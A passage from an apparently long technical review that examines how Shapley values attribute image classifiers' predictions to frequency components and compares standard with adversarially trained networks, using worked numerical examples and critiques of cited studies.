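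Negative values can arise in the same way. In a second experiment, a network used the weights and lengths of abalone, a kind of shellfish, to predict whether they were older or younger than the median. With random filling, one of these tightly correlated measurements received a large negative value on average over the whole dataset, as if knowing it made the network less accurate. Frye and colleagues attribute such values to unrealistic combinations of features. A frequency component might likewise receive a negative value because of how the network responds to scrambled pictures, rather than because the component makes the photograph harder to classify.

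They propose staying within the data distribution, either by training a generative model to fill in what is missing or by training a second model to predict the value of each coalition directly. A generative model could add plausible fur to a blurred image of a dog. But if the coarse waves were enough to predict the fur, the model would restore it whenever the fine waves were absent. The classifier's output would then hardly change, and the fine waves would get little credit even if the classifier depended on them.

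The opposite error can also occur: a wave that the network ignores can get credit for what it implies about other waves. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between realistic and unrealistic filling a catch-22. Frye and colleagues show that, for a perfect model, their version of Shapley values measures how well each feature predicts the label. In a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, its values agreed with those from training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features. Their version is more useful for finding out what the data contain than what a particular network does with them.

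Training new networks on filtered pictures has a similar limitation. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures that kept only their own high frequencies and took the low ones from other images. It fitted the training pictures well but did poorly on new ones. This is some evidence of how well high frequencies predict a label, but a network trained on ordinary pictures might use them quite differently. Jo and Bengio's results are also ambiguous, since ordinary networks may have done worse on the filtered pictures because they relied on the missing frequencies or because such pictures were unfamiliar.

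*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces misleading Shapley values to coalitions that should not count. The original theory allows any group of people to form, but some sets of features don't make a sensible input. For frequency components, one could allow only orders that run from coarse to fine, so that every intermediate image is a blurred photograph. In the three-band game, that leaves only the order L, M, H, which gives the high frequencies 0.05 instead of 0.017. The drawback is that coarser components always join before the finer ones that might have made them unnecessary.

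Testing a network on unfamiliar pictures is less of a problem when the question is whether the network is vulnerable. Attackers may submit pictures unlike any in the training data, so a poor response to them is a real weakness. The results still depend on how the pictures are altered, since tests that delete frequencies and tests that add noise can give conflicting results about the effects of adversarial training.

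### Zero, noise or another photograph

A better argument for a baseline of zero than the one Chen and colleagues give is that zero is close to the mean of a typical coefficient. A wave's position varies almost at random from one photograph to the next, so over a large collection its coefficients point in all directions and average out near zero. Black, the equivalent baseline for pixels, is far from a typical pixel's mean. But nearly every photograph contains some of each wave, so a strength of zero is not typical, and a picture with a whole ring missing is unusual.

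Luo and colleagues compared three ways to fill an absent band in I-ASIDE, which assigns Shapley values to eight frequency bands. They filled it with zeros, random complex numbers, or the same band from another image in the dataset. They report that the three methods performed rather similarly on a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet-v2-S, both trained on ImageNet. This is some evidence that a broad spectral profile doesn't depend on filling absent bands with zeros.

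However, the agreement between zeros and random numbers may mean little. The random numbers had an average squared magnitude of 1. Under Luo and colleagues' definition of the Fourier transform, noise of that size in every coefficient of a 224×224 image changes each pixel by only about one brightness level out of 255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The noise was therefore practically zero, unless their software scales the transform differently.

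Replacement with another image is a more demanding test, but the comparison covers only rescaled averages over many images. Two baselines could give profiles this similar and still assign different values to a wave in one photograph, such as a fine wave in the picture of a plane in a clear sky. The comparison therefore supports I-ASIDE's use of zeros much more than it supports Chen and colleagues' positive and negative components.

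*Hide and Seek* (2026), which deletes regions of pixels, avoids depending on a single baseline. It fills each deleted region in seven ways, including black, white and blur, because each has its own side effects. Blur, for instance, destroys detail but usually leaves the region's average colour intact. Frequency components could be tested with several baselines too. If a component's Shapley value stayed negative whether the component was replaced with zeros, waves from other photographs or generated detail, the choice of baseline probably wouldn't explain the sign.

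### Equal shares can hide very different networks

Kumar and colleagues also object to dividing products such as $x_1x_2x_3$ equally among their factors. With $x_1=1$, $x_2=2$, $x_3=10$ and a baseline of zero, the product is 20 and each factor gets 6.67. This division is defensible because the product falls to zero if any factor is removed, but the equal shares don't show that the factors contribute only in combination.

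For waves, that missing information matters more than the division. Three networks could each gain 0.60 in probability from the same three waves in different ways. In the first network, each wave adds 0.20 independently. The second gains the 0.60 only when all three waves are present. The third gains the full 0.60 from any one of them.

| Network | Value of one wave | Value of two waves | Value of all three | Shapley value of each wave | Loss when one wave is deleted |
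|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves add up | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All three needed | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Any one is enough | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

The Shapley values are identical, but the networks rely on each wave to very different degrees. Deleting one wave from the full picture tells the networks apart, but the result would also be zero for a network that ignored the wave. Distinguishing a redundant wave from an unused one requires testing combinations of waves. Chen and colleagues cite research on interactions between features but do not measure interactions between waves.

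In photographs, a feature's Shapley value can even have the opposite sign to the effect of adding that feature when the main evidence is already visible. *Seeing Through Distractions* gives the example of a stove whose visible parts already produce a raw score of 9.00 for "stove". Adding the fire lowers the score to 7.80, but the fire's Shapley value is 3.60 because it raises the score when little else is visible. In a picture of a flagpole, adding the American flag lowers the score from 9.87 to 7.05, but the flag's Shapley value is 3.76. The researchers selected 354 such regions for a ResNet-50 because their effect changed sign, so the examples show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

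Their alternative is the least core, another rule from cooperative game theory. It looks for shares that add up to the full value and leave no coalition with less than it could earn alone, or, where that is impossible, make the worst shortfall $\varepsilon$ as small as possible. A player $i$ can then never receive more than

$$V(N)-V(N\setminus\{i\})+\varepsilon,$$

which is what it adds to everything else, plus the shortfall. This rule gave the fire 0.85 and the flag 1.77. Both are still positive, and the rule has drawbacks of its own. It can allow many different sets of shares, and it imposes one condition for every coalition, so *Seeing Through Distractions* had to rely on a sample of them.

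A positive Shapley value doesn't show that more of a feature would help, either. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At $x=1$ the feature has a Shapley value of 2, but the function is at its peak, so any change in $x$ lowers the output. Similarly, a wave could have a positive value at its present strength in a photograph and still mislead the network if an attacker strengthened or shifted it.

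### How far the general criticisms apply to waves

Some later criticisms of Shapley values apply even when the values are calculated exactly. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) considers classifiers whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that is enough to fix the prediction, and proves that for some of these classifiers an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. It doesn't show that this happens in image networks. The result also depends on this definition of relevance, which ignores how often a feature changes the output on other inputs.

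*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete all at once. In 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining with a different random seed changed which feature ranked first. This may be less of a problem for waves than for pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, but the coefficients of different waves are nearly uncorrelated across photographs, because shifting a scene changes the phases of different waves by different amounts. Two waves can still carry the same information about a class, and one trained network may use the first while another uses the second. A claim about convolutional networks in general therefore needs values from several separately trained networks.

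*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods whose values add up to the model's output and are linear across models, which includes the Shapley value. It proves that, for fairly flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for instance when its input changes slightly or when it may rely on spurious features. The paper recommends stating the practical question first, because running the model repeatedly to answer it can work better than many elaborate attributions. To find out whether a network needs the frequencies beyond a certain radius, one can remove them from a thousand photographs and count the errors. Shapley values are more useful for choosing which of the 256 patches in a CIFAR-10 spectrum to test this way, and in which images.

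## What do the average values show for standard and adversarially trained networks?

Low-frequency components have the highest average Shapley values in both standard and adversarially trained networks. The two differ mainly at high frequencies. After an attack, high frequencies lower the standard network's score for the true class but have little effect on the adversarially trained network's score. Chen and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10, and results from three other methods broadly support the conclusion that adversarial training makes a network rely mainly on low frequencies. It is less clear how much a standard network gains from high frequencies in ordinary photographs, because measuring single components and measuring whole bands can give different results.

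### Ordinary and attacked images

Chen and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on ordinary images and another on adversarial examples made with ten steps of PGD within the usual limit of 8/255. They computed Shapley values for ordinary images and for images attacked with 20 steps, and averaged the values at each frequency from 0 to 16. They do not state the frequency at which "high" begins in this analysis.

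In the standard network, low frequencies had clearly positive averages on ordinary images, and high frequencies had averages near zero. On attacked images, the high-frequency averages were clearly negative. In the adversarially trained network, low frequencies had strongly positive averages and high frequencies stayed near zero, whether or not the images had been attacked.

A successful attack must lower the sum of the values, because they add up to the network's probability for the true class on the image minus its probability on the flat picture. If these probabilities are 0.9 for an ordinary image and 0.1 for the flat picture, the values add up to 0.8. An attack that pushes the first probability close to zero lowers the total to about −0.1, a fall of about 0.9 for any network with these probabilities. The arithmetic doesn't determine which values fall, but in the experiment the high frequencies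 dropped below zero. Coarser components probably still support the true class in an attacked image, because if the high frequencies add up to less than −0.1, the rest must add up to more than zero.

The same reasoning applies to the adversarially trained network. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the 20-step attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 84% to 46%, so its average total must fall too. Its high-frequency averages hardly change, so most of the fall must come from low or middle frequencies, even though the low-frequency averages remain positive.

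Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with VGG16, an older 16-layer convolutional network, and with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using the first ten images of each class for CIFAR-100. Both networks showed a similar difference between standard and adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, however, the standard network's averages on attacked images were closer to zero, so high frequencies had a weaker negative effect after an attack.

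### Many small values can outweigh a few large ones

Chen and colleagues interpret the standard network's average values for high frequencies in two incompatible ways. They first call the values on ordinary images "nearly zero" and conclude that the network barely uses high frequencies. They then cite the same plot as evidence that high frequencies have a "remarkable positive impact".

The contradiction matters because they use the second description to explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. They suggest that the network becomes harder to fool by giving up useful information in the high frequencies. If the standard network barely used that information, giving it up would lower accuracy only slightly, and the observed drop would need another explanation.

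Both descriptions could be partly right, because an average per component is not a band's total contribution. On a square grid, the first ring of players around the centre has 8 members and the seventh has 56. Suppose the values are as follows:

| Ring | Players | Average value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (low frequencies) | 8 | 0.02 | 0.160 |
| Seventh (high frequencies) | 56 | 0.003 | 0.168 |

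The average value in the outer ring is less than a sixth of that in the inner ring, but the outer ring contributes slightly more in total. A plot of averages would make the outer ring look unimportant.

The imbalance is just as large in the grid that Chen and colleagues used. Of its 256 patches, 13 have their centres within radius 4 of the zero frequency and 144 have them beyond radius 12. If the 13 inner patches averaged 0.03, the 144 outer ones would need to average only 0.0027 to match their total. Sampling error is too small to hide an average of 0.0027, but it is hard to tell from zero on the plot for the standard network, whose axis runs from −0.02 to 0.08.

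Chen and colleagues found in repeated measurements that the high-frequency averages on ordinary images are smaller in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one. This fits the idea that the standard network gets some benefit from high frequencies, but doesn't show how much. A total for each ring would show how much credit the high frequencies receive in this game, but the paper gives only averages, and totals would depend on how finely the spectrum is divided. An average near zero, for a component or a band, can also result from large positive and negative values in different images cancelling out.

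### Filling the gaps with other photographs

De Mijolla and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with adversarial training using perturbations of up to 8/255. To compute the Shapley values, they replaced missing frequency components with those from other photographs instead of setting them to zero.

For a picture of a horse, the standard network's prediction depended on high frequencies, while the adversarially trained network's depended only on waves near the centre of the spectrum. De Mijolla and colleagues then attacked each network separately, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. The standard network classified the horse as a ship, an error the Shapley values attributed to high frequencies. The adversarially trained network still classified it correctly. Averages over the dataset showed the same trend.

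They found a similar difference on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as "primate" and "insect". Adversarial training here allowed changes of up to 4/255. Each of the 25 frequency bands was a single player, so its value is the total for the band. The shift towards low frequencies therefore can't be an artifact of averaging over many fine components.

The heights of the two networks' curves are harder to compare than their shapes, because adversarially trained networks usually give the true class a lower probability on ordinary images. Their Shapley values therefore add up to a smaller total, so a band's value can be lower even if its share of the total is not.

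The choice of baseline may also explain why high frequencies seem to matter more in this study than in Chen and colleagues' study. When the gaps are filled from other photographs, high frequencies can receive larger Shapley values because they replace misleading detail, as with the plane in a clear sky. If a network's output doesn't depend on fine detail, high frequencies get a value of zero under either baseline. Filling the gaps from other photographs can therefore widen the difference between the two networks.

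### Deleting one frequency from the full picture

A simpler method, Occluded Frequency, avoids averaging over coalitions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, delete one frequency from the complete image and record how much the score for a class drops:

$$O_i=f_c(X)-f_c(X_{-i})$$

$X_{-i}$ is the image without frequency $i$, and $f_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$. The method uses the discrete cosine transform, which is similar to the Fourier transform but uses only real numbers, and deletes all components of the same frequency together.

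The comparison covered a standard ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of it on each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The lowest frequency had the highest average Shapley value in all the networks. In the adversarially trained ones, the middle and high frequencies had values close to zero, and low frequencies accounted for most of the total.

Occluded Frequency, like any method that deletes waves from the full image, can give a redundant wave the same low score as an unused one. A Shapley value is less likely to miss a redundant wave, because many coalitions leave out the waves that could replace it. Chen and colleagues also found average Shapley values near zero for high frequencies after adversarial training, so redundancy alone probably doesn't explain the low scores.

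The high score of the lowest frequency is less informative, because the lowest component in a cosine transform is the image's mean, and deleting it shifts the brightness of the whole picture. Chen and colleagues keep the mean in every coalition, so these brightness shifts don't affect their low-frequency values.

In another experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues altered one photograph until a network's internal response to it resembled the network's response to a second photograph. Most of the alterations were at low frequencies for the adversarially trained network and at middle frequencies for the standard network. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that a standard network's most useful information on CIFAR-10 lay between the low and high frequencies.

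### Coarse waves from one photograph, fine waves from another

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different class, and varied the cutoff between them. As the cutoff rises, the hybrid changes from almost entirely the second photograph to almost entirely the first. They call the cutoff at which a network chooses the two classes equally often the reversal frequency. The lower it is, the fewer low frequencies are needed to outweigh all the higher ones.

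For a standard ResNet-18 on grey CIFAR-10 pictures, the reversal frequency was 0.528 of the highest frequency along an axis, or about 8.4 cycles per image. For a ResNet-18 also trained to imitate activity in the visual cortex of mice, it was 0.371, or 5.9 cycles. The coarsest 22% of coefficients therefore balanced the rest in the standard network, compared with 11% in the mouse-trained network. The mouse-trained network was also harder to fool. The smallest successful attack changed its input pixels by up to 3.1 brightness levels on average, compared with 1.3 for the standard network.

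Li and colleagues then tested 17 networks trained on colour CIFAR-10 pictures. Six had standard training, seven had adversarial training, two were trained against ordinary corruptions such as noise and fog, and two filtered the image before classifying it. All eleven networks designed for robustness favoured low frequencies more than the standard ones did. Successful attacks on them also had more of their power at low frequencies.

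Hybrid pictures have an advantage over filtered ones because no part of their spectrum is empty. General fragility also would not obviously raise or lower the reversal frequency. But the test measures only the balance between two sets of waves, so a lower reversal frequency could mean that a network uses coarse waves more or fine waves less.

Several results show that robustness involves more than a preference for low frequencies. Fooling a network trained to imitate activity in monkey visual cortex took attacks about 37% larger than fooling its standard counterpart, but the frequency below which half of the attack's power lay was almost the same for both. The reversal frequency fell only from 0.426 to 0.376. In networks that blurred their input, moderate blur improved accuracy on corrupted pictures, but stronger blur reduced it. Two adversarially trained ImageNet networks had lower reversal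 frequencies than a standard one but did worse on corrupted pictures, probably because they were less accurate to begin with.

Shao and colleagues studied networks that imitate human brain activity. The more robust ones were more sensitive to the coarsest waves and to the human channel, but less sensitive to waves between 7 and 14 cycles per image. Dividing the frequencies only into low and high would hide this alternation.

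### Profiles of other architectures

Luo and colleagues used I-ASIDE to compare many ImageNet networks. Their profiles show how much the preference for low frequencies depends on a network's design, although the comparison did not focus on adversarial training.

Trained networks had uneven profiles, while networks with random weights had flat ones. The flat profiles show that no band helps an untrained network to classify, but the network may still respond to some bands more strongly than to others. I-ASIDE averages changes in the log-probability of the true class, and an untrained network's responses are unrelated to the true class. Even if coarse waves changed its output much more than fine ones, the changes would raise that log-probability about as often as they lowered it, and would largely cancel. The profiles therefore don't establish Luo and colleagues' conclusion that untrained networks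 have no preference for any part of the spectrum.

The same explanation may apply to their experiment with wrong labels. They trained three convolutional networks on Caltech101, which has about a hundred classes of objects, and replaced between 20% and 100% of the labels with random ones. The profiles became flatter as the share of random labels grew. Luo and colleagues infer that wrong labels make networks use more high-frequency information. But networks also learn less about the true classes from random labels, which could flatten the profiles even if the networks don't use high frequencies more.

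Among properly trained networks, the transformers ViT, Swin and MaxViT had similar profiles and favoured low frequencies more than most convolutional networks did. EfficientNet, a convolutional network whose layout comes partly from an automated search, had a profile close to theirs and favoured low frequencies more than ResNet-18 and the older AlexNet did. Using convolutions therefore does not inevitably make a network depend strongly on high frequencies. The number of adjustable weights in a network did not predict its profile.

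I-ASIDE's rescaling prevents any band in these profiles from appearing harmful. It also always sets one band to zero, so a rescaled profile can never be exactly flat, although Luo and colleagues assume a flat profile of one eighth per band for untrained networks.

A robustness score summarizes each profile in one number. It is the absolute difference between the weighted sum of the profile's values and that of a flat profile. The lowest band has a weight of 1, and each further band has 0.75 times the weight of the one before. A network that used only the lowest band would score 0.52, and a flat profile would score 0. The score is meant to reward the use of low frequencies, but a network that used only the highest band would still score 0.30. This flaw matters little as long as real networks all lean towards low frequencies.

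The scores correlate with resistance to image corruptions and adversarial attacks. But Luo and colleagues chose the factor of 0.75 because it gave the best correlation with robustness, so the correlations are probably stronger than they would be for new networks. Still, adjusting one number is unlikely to create a consistent relationship by itself. A fairer test would choose the factor using some networks and measure the correlation on others.

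### Why noise can give the opposite answer

The methods above all indicate that adversarial training concentrates a network on low frequencies. The noise-masking experiment of Subramanian and colleagues seems to contradict this, since stronger adversarial training made their networks sensitive to noise over a wider range of frequencies. They consider their results qualitatively consistent with those of Li and colleagues, partly because the networks' channels are centred on what they call a low-frequency band. That description is questionable for ResNet-50, whose channel is centred on 39 cycles per image, in the upper half of the range they tested.

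A better explanation is that deleting a band and adding noise to it measure different things. Deletion shows how much the network gains from the photograph's own waves in that band, while noise shows how much disturbance the network can withstand there. The amount it can withstand depends on both how it responds to the band and how much more evidence it has than it needs.

Suppose two networks each add up evidence from three frequency bands and classify an image correctly if the total is at least 9. Each band's evidence is its strength in the image times the network's weight for that band. Noise in a band reduces the total by the noise's strength times the same weight. The numbers below are invented.

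| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in the photograph | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Standard network: weight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Evidence (total 15) | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of the total | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Noise needed to reach 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Adversarially trained network: weight | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Evidence (total 9.6) | 8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of the total | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| Noise needed to reach 9 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

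The evidence from the bands is additive, so with a baseline of zero it equals the Shapley values. These values show that the adversarially trained network relies more on low frequencies. But its margin is only 0.6, compared with 6 for the standard network, so weaker noise is enough to make it fail in every band. If the strongest noise in the experiment had a strength of 4, the standard network would fail only with noise in the high band, while the adversarially trained network would fail with noise in any of the three bands. The adversarially trained network would then appear to have a wider channel, even though its weight is lower in every band.

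Something similar may have happened in the masking experiment, because its pale grey pictures probably left the less accurate networks little margin for error. Noise tests can also agree with deletion tests, as Yin and colleagues' single-wave test did on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

The two kinds of test also differ in how much they can change the image. Deleting a band is the same as adding its negative, so the change can be no stronger than the band itself. High frequencies are weak in photographs, so deleting them can do only limited damage, whereas an experimenter can add noise of any strength. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that noise did more harm than removal in two models that process both images and text, especially at the frequencies where the models were best at detecting faint patterns.

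Relying on low frequencies protects a network against the loss of fine detail, but not necessarily against noise that also affects the low frequencies. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) describes a network that was pushed towards low frequencies by training that penalised large weights. It coped better than an ordinary network when the images lost resolution, but its accuracy fell faster under noise that covered the whole spectrum. The paper suggests that the network had lost redundant features that could have helped it when noise disturbed the coarse structure of the images.

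"High" refers to different frequencies in these studies. The finest stripes along either axis of a CIFAR-10 picture have 16 cycles per image, which would fall in the masking experiment's band centred on 14. That experiment also has three finer bands, so the CIFAR-10 averages don't measure sensitivity to noise at 56 or 112 cycles. The Restricted ImageNet results of de Mijolla and colleagues are a closer comparison, because those pictures are 224 pixels wide, like the ones in the masking experiment.

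## How much do the values differ between images and between classes?

Shapley values vary so much between images that high-frequency components can be good evidence for the right answer in one image and count against it in another. Chen and colleagues call this variation instance disparity. Because of it, the near-zero average they found for high frequencies in a standard network may describe few individual images. The values also differ between classes, and adversarial training tends to protect least the classes in which high frequencies affect a standard network most.

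### A goldfish and a shark

Chen and colleagues illustrate how the values differ with two ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 with standard training. They rebuilt each photograph twice, once from the components with positive Shapley values and once from those with negative values. For a goldfish, the positive components are mostly low frequencies and show the body of the fish, much as a person would see it. The negative components are mostly middle and high frequencies and show the fish's outline and other texture. For a shark, the positive components mainly show the outline, which high frequencies carry.

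They don't explain the difference. It is possibly because an orange body nearly identifies a goldfish, while an outline with fins fits many kinds of fish. A grey shark in blue water has no such distinctive colour, so its outline may be the better clue. Recolouring the goldfish would test this guess. The network's response to scrambled pictures may also contribute, as it may with any negative value in this game.

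The heat maps of the two photographs have axis labels for a 16-by-16 grid, although the paper describes a 32-by-32 grid for ImageNet. If the labels are right, each patch covers 14 by 14 coefficients, and the patches around the centre include waves of up to 13 cycles per image. These "low-frequency" patches would then include much of the visible shape.

Random error can't explain the strongest patches. The colour scales in heat maps for five more ImageNet pictures reach values between 0.10 and 0.30. Because no step can change a probability by more than 1, the standard error with 1,000 orders is at most $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.03$, and probably far less. Even 0.10 is more than three times that limit.

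### Separating the images from the sampling

The estimated value $\hat\phi$ of a patch varies between images for two reasons. The true value $\phi$ differs, and each estimate contains sampling error. With $m$ orders per image and a marginal contribution of variance $\sigma^2$, the two sources add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi)=\mathrm{Var}(\phi)+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

On CIFAR-10, the square root of the second term is about 0.00095 for an average patch. If the standard deviation of the estimates between images were 0.02, removing the sampling error would lower it only to 0.01998.

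Chen and colleagues plotted each source of variation separately. In the first plot, the error bars show the standard deviation between images, which they call large but don't quantify. The vertical axis runs from −0.05 to 0.20, so a sampling error of 0.00095 would take up less than half a percent of its height. Any visible error bar must therefore come almost entirely from differences between images.

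The second plot shows how repeatable the average is. Its caption defines the error bars as twice the standard error over five repetitions of the measurement, although the text describes them as variation between images. Small bars mean that the average is stable, but the values could still differ greatly between images.

Some of the spread between images has little to do with frequency. The values for a photograph that the network recognises with a probability of 0.95 add up to more than the values for one that it recognises with 0.40. Dividing each value by the image's total would correct for this, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing so. Differences in a positive total can change the size of a component's value, but not its sign.

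### What an average of zero can hide

Suppose the high frequencies of four images have values of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. Their average is zero, but their average size, ignoring the signs, is 0.15. If a network never responded to high frequencies, both averages would be zero.

The average doesn't determine the effect on accuracy either. Suppose that the values simply add to what the coarse waves provide, and that the network is right when the probability of the true class exceeds 0.5:

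| Image | Value of the high frequencies | Output if coarse waves alone give 0.55 | Output if coarse waves alone give 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| B | +0.1 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| D | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Correct without high frequencies | | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Correct with high frequencies | | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Adding the high frequencies reduces the number of correct answers by two in one case and increases it by two in the other, although the average value is zero in both.

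Real high-frequency values also seem to be much larger than their averages. Chen and colleagues computed the average size of the high-frequency values for each CIFAR-10 class in a standard ResNet-18, defining high frequencies as those above 70% of the largest frequency. They plotted the ten results on a scale from 0.025 to 0.060. Sampling error alone would produce an average size of about 0.0008, roughly a thirtieth of 0.025, so few of the values' signs would be in doubt.

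An average size of 0.04 for the high-frequency values also implies that the positive and negative values nearly cancel, unless the plot uses a different scale from the rest of the paper. The paper defines high frequencies as those beyond 70% of the distance from the centre of the spectrum, but doesn't specify whether it measures that distance to the corner, which gives about 60 of the 256 patches, or to the edge, which gives about 160. If their signs were ignored, the high-frequency values would add up to between 2.4 and 6.4, but the signed values of all 256 patches can't add up to more than 1 if the output is a probability.

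Some of this cancellation may happen within a single image. If half of the fine waves in every photograph had a value of +0.04 and the other half −0.04, the band's average would be zero in every image. The average size of the values can't distinguish this from the case where high frequencies help in some images and hurt in others. The plot of standard deviations between images and the goldfish and shark examples suggest that both kinds of cancellation occur.

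### Helpful and harmful waves at every frequency

Chen and colleagues also counted the influential components at each frequency, meaning those whose Shapley value, ignoring the sign, was more than 20% of the largest at that frequency. In a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, influential positive and influential negative components each made up at least a tenth of the total at every frequency. Both shares were higher at low frequencies.

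This threshold is lenient because it shrinks with the values. If all the true values at some frequency were zero, the estimates would contain only sampling error. With normally distributed error and 50 components, the largest estimate would typically be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, so the threshold would be half a standard error. Pure noise would then easily pass the test, with about 30% of the components counted as influential and positive and another 30% as influential and negative. The average sizes are better evidence that the high-frequency values are real, because these averages are far larger than the sampling error.

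From these counts, Chen and colleagues conclude that a component's contribution is not necessarily related to its frequency. They are right that frequency doesn't determine the sign, since low-frequency components can contribute negatively and high-frequency ones positively. But frequency does predict the contribution to some extent, because their averages are clearly positive at low frequencies and near zero at high ones. The mixture of signs also gives them a possible explanation for attacks that succeed using low frequencies alone.

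Over many CIFAR-10 images, a typical high-frequency component raises the standard network's output for the true class about as much as it lowers it. It is therefore wrong to say that this network ignores high frequencies, if that means they have no effect. The adversarially trained network may come closer to ignoring them, but an average near zero isn't enough to establish this. One would also need the average magnitude of the values, which Chen and colleagues report only for standard networks.

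### A different cutoff for each image

A simpler experiment also found large differences between images. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They filtered 400 pictures from SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions, at a series of frequency cutoffs, keeping only the waves below the cutoff in one series and only those above it in the other. For each picture, they recorded the smallest cutoff at which Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer.

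The cutoffs varied widely in both series. In the examples that Wani and colleagues plot, the model's output shifted gradually away from its original answer, well before the answer changed. No single boundary separated the waves that the answer depended on from the rest.

The two series aren't equally informative. When the filter removes coarse waves, the smallest cutoff that changes the model's answer shows how many of those waves the model can lose. When the filter removes fine waves, the smallest cutoff is the most severe blur, which leaves only the coarsest waves. Wani and colleagues interpret changed answers at small cutoffs in this second series as evidence of sensitivity to losing high frequencies, but a change under severe blur is weak evidence about the finest waves. The largest cutoff at which the answer still differs would be a better measure.

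Each picture also has its own question. Counting people may require finer detail than naming the colour of a wall, so some of the variation comes from the questions rather than the pictures. A classifier performs the same task on every image, so its Shapley values are easier to interpret in this respect.

Object size probably explains some of the disparity in both studies. If a photographer steps back until a shark looks half as large, the details of its outline double in frequency. With a fixed boundary, the same fin may then be middle-frequency in one picture and high-frequency in another. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), which describes a method for finding the pixels behind a prediction, gives each image its own cutoff and groups its examples by whether that cutoff is low, intermediate or high. Measuring frequency in cycles per object instead of cycles per image would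 show how much of the disparity comes from size.

### Why adversarial training protects some classes better

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, and a standard network classifies all ten classes fairly well. Adversarial training makes the classes much less equal. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured the error rates of a network similar to a ResNet-18. The attacks stayed within the usual limit of 8/255:

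| Class | Error on ordinary images, standard training | Error on ordinary images, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The standard network misclassified every image in all four classes when attacked. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in each class, but by almost four times as much for cars as for cats.

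Chen and colleagues found that, in the standard network, the Shapley values of high frequencies tend to be larger in magnitude for birds, cats, deer and dogs than for cars, horses, ships and trucks. The first four classes are also harder to protect from adversarial attacks. Across all ten classes, the average magnitude of the high-frequency values in the standard network correlates at −0.8765 with the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. A VGG16 showed a similar relationship.

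If adversarial training sacrifices high-frequency information, as they suggest, the classes that depended on it more would lose more of the information used to recognize them. This would also fit the second column of error rates in the table, where cats and dogs lose far more accuracy on ordinary images than cars and ships do.

Ten classes are few for estimating a correlation. The usual method converts the correlation $r$ into a quantity with a roughly bell-shaped error:

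$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}=-1.36,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{10-3}}=0.38$$

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.97 to −0.55, so the relationship could be nearly perfect or only moderately strong. A correlation of the same size across the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 would have an interval from about −0.92 to −0.82, but Chen and colleagues don't report a correlation for that dataset.

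Even this interval may be too narrow, because it treats the ten classes as independent examples. Four are vehicles and six are animals, and the vehicles are relatively easy to protect against attack. Any property that distinguishes vehicles from animals would therefore correlate with accuracy under attack, even if it had no effect on that accuracy. The horse is the most informative case, though it is only one class, because it is an animal with relatively high accuracy under attack and small high-frequency values, as Chen and colleagues would predict.

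### Hard classes without any frequencies

Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that adversarial training favours classes that are already easy. They prove this for a simple problem with two classes whose features follow bell curves, one wider than the other. The wider class is harder because more of its examples fall near the other class.

In a version with one feature, the easy class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can move any example by 1. A standard classifier minimises errors on ordinary examples, which puts its boundary at −0.34. The attack shifts the centres to −1 and 1, so an adversarially trained classifier, which minimises errors after the attack, puts its boundary at 0.24.

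| Error rate | Easy class, ordinary | Hard class, ordinary | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

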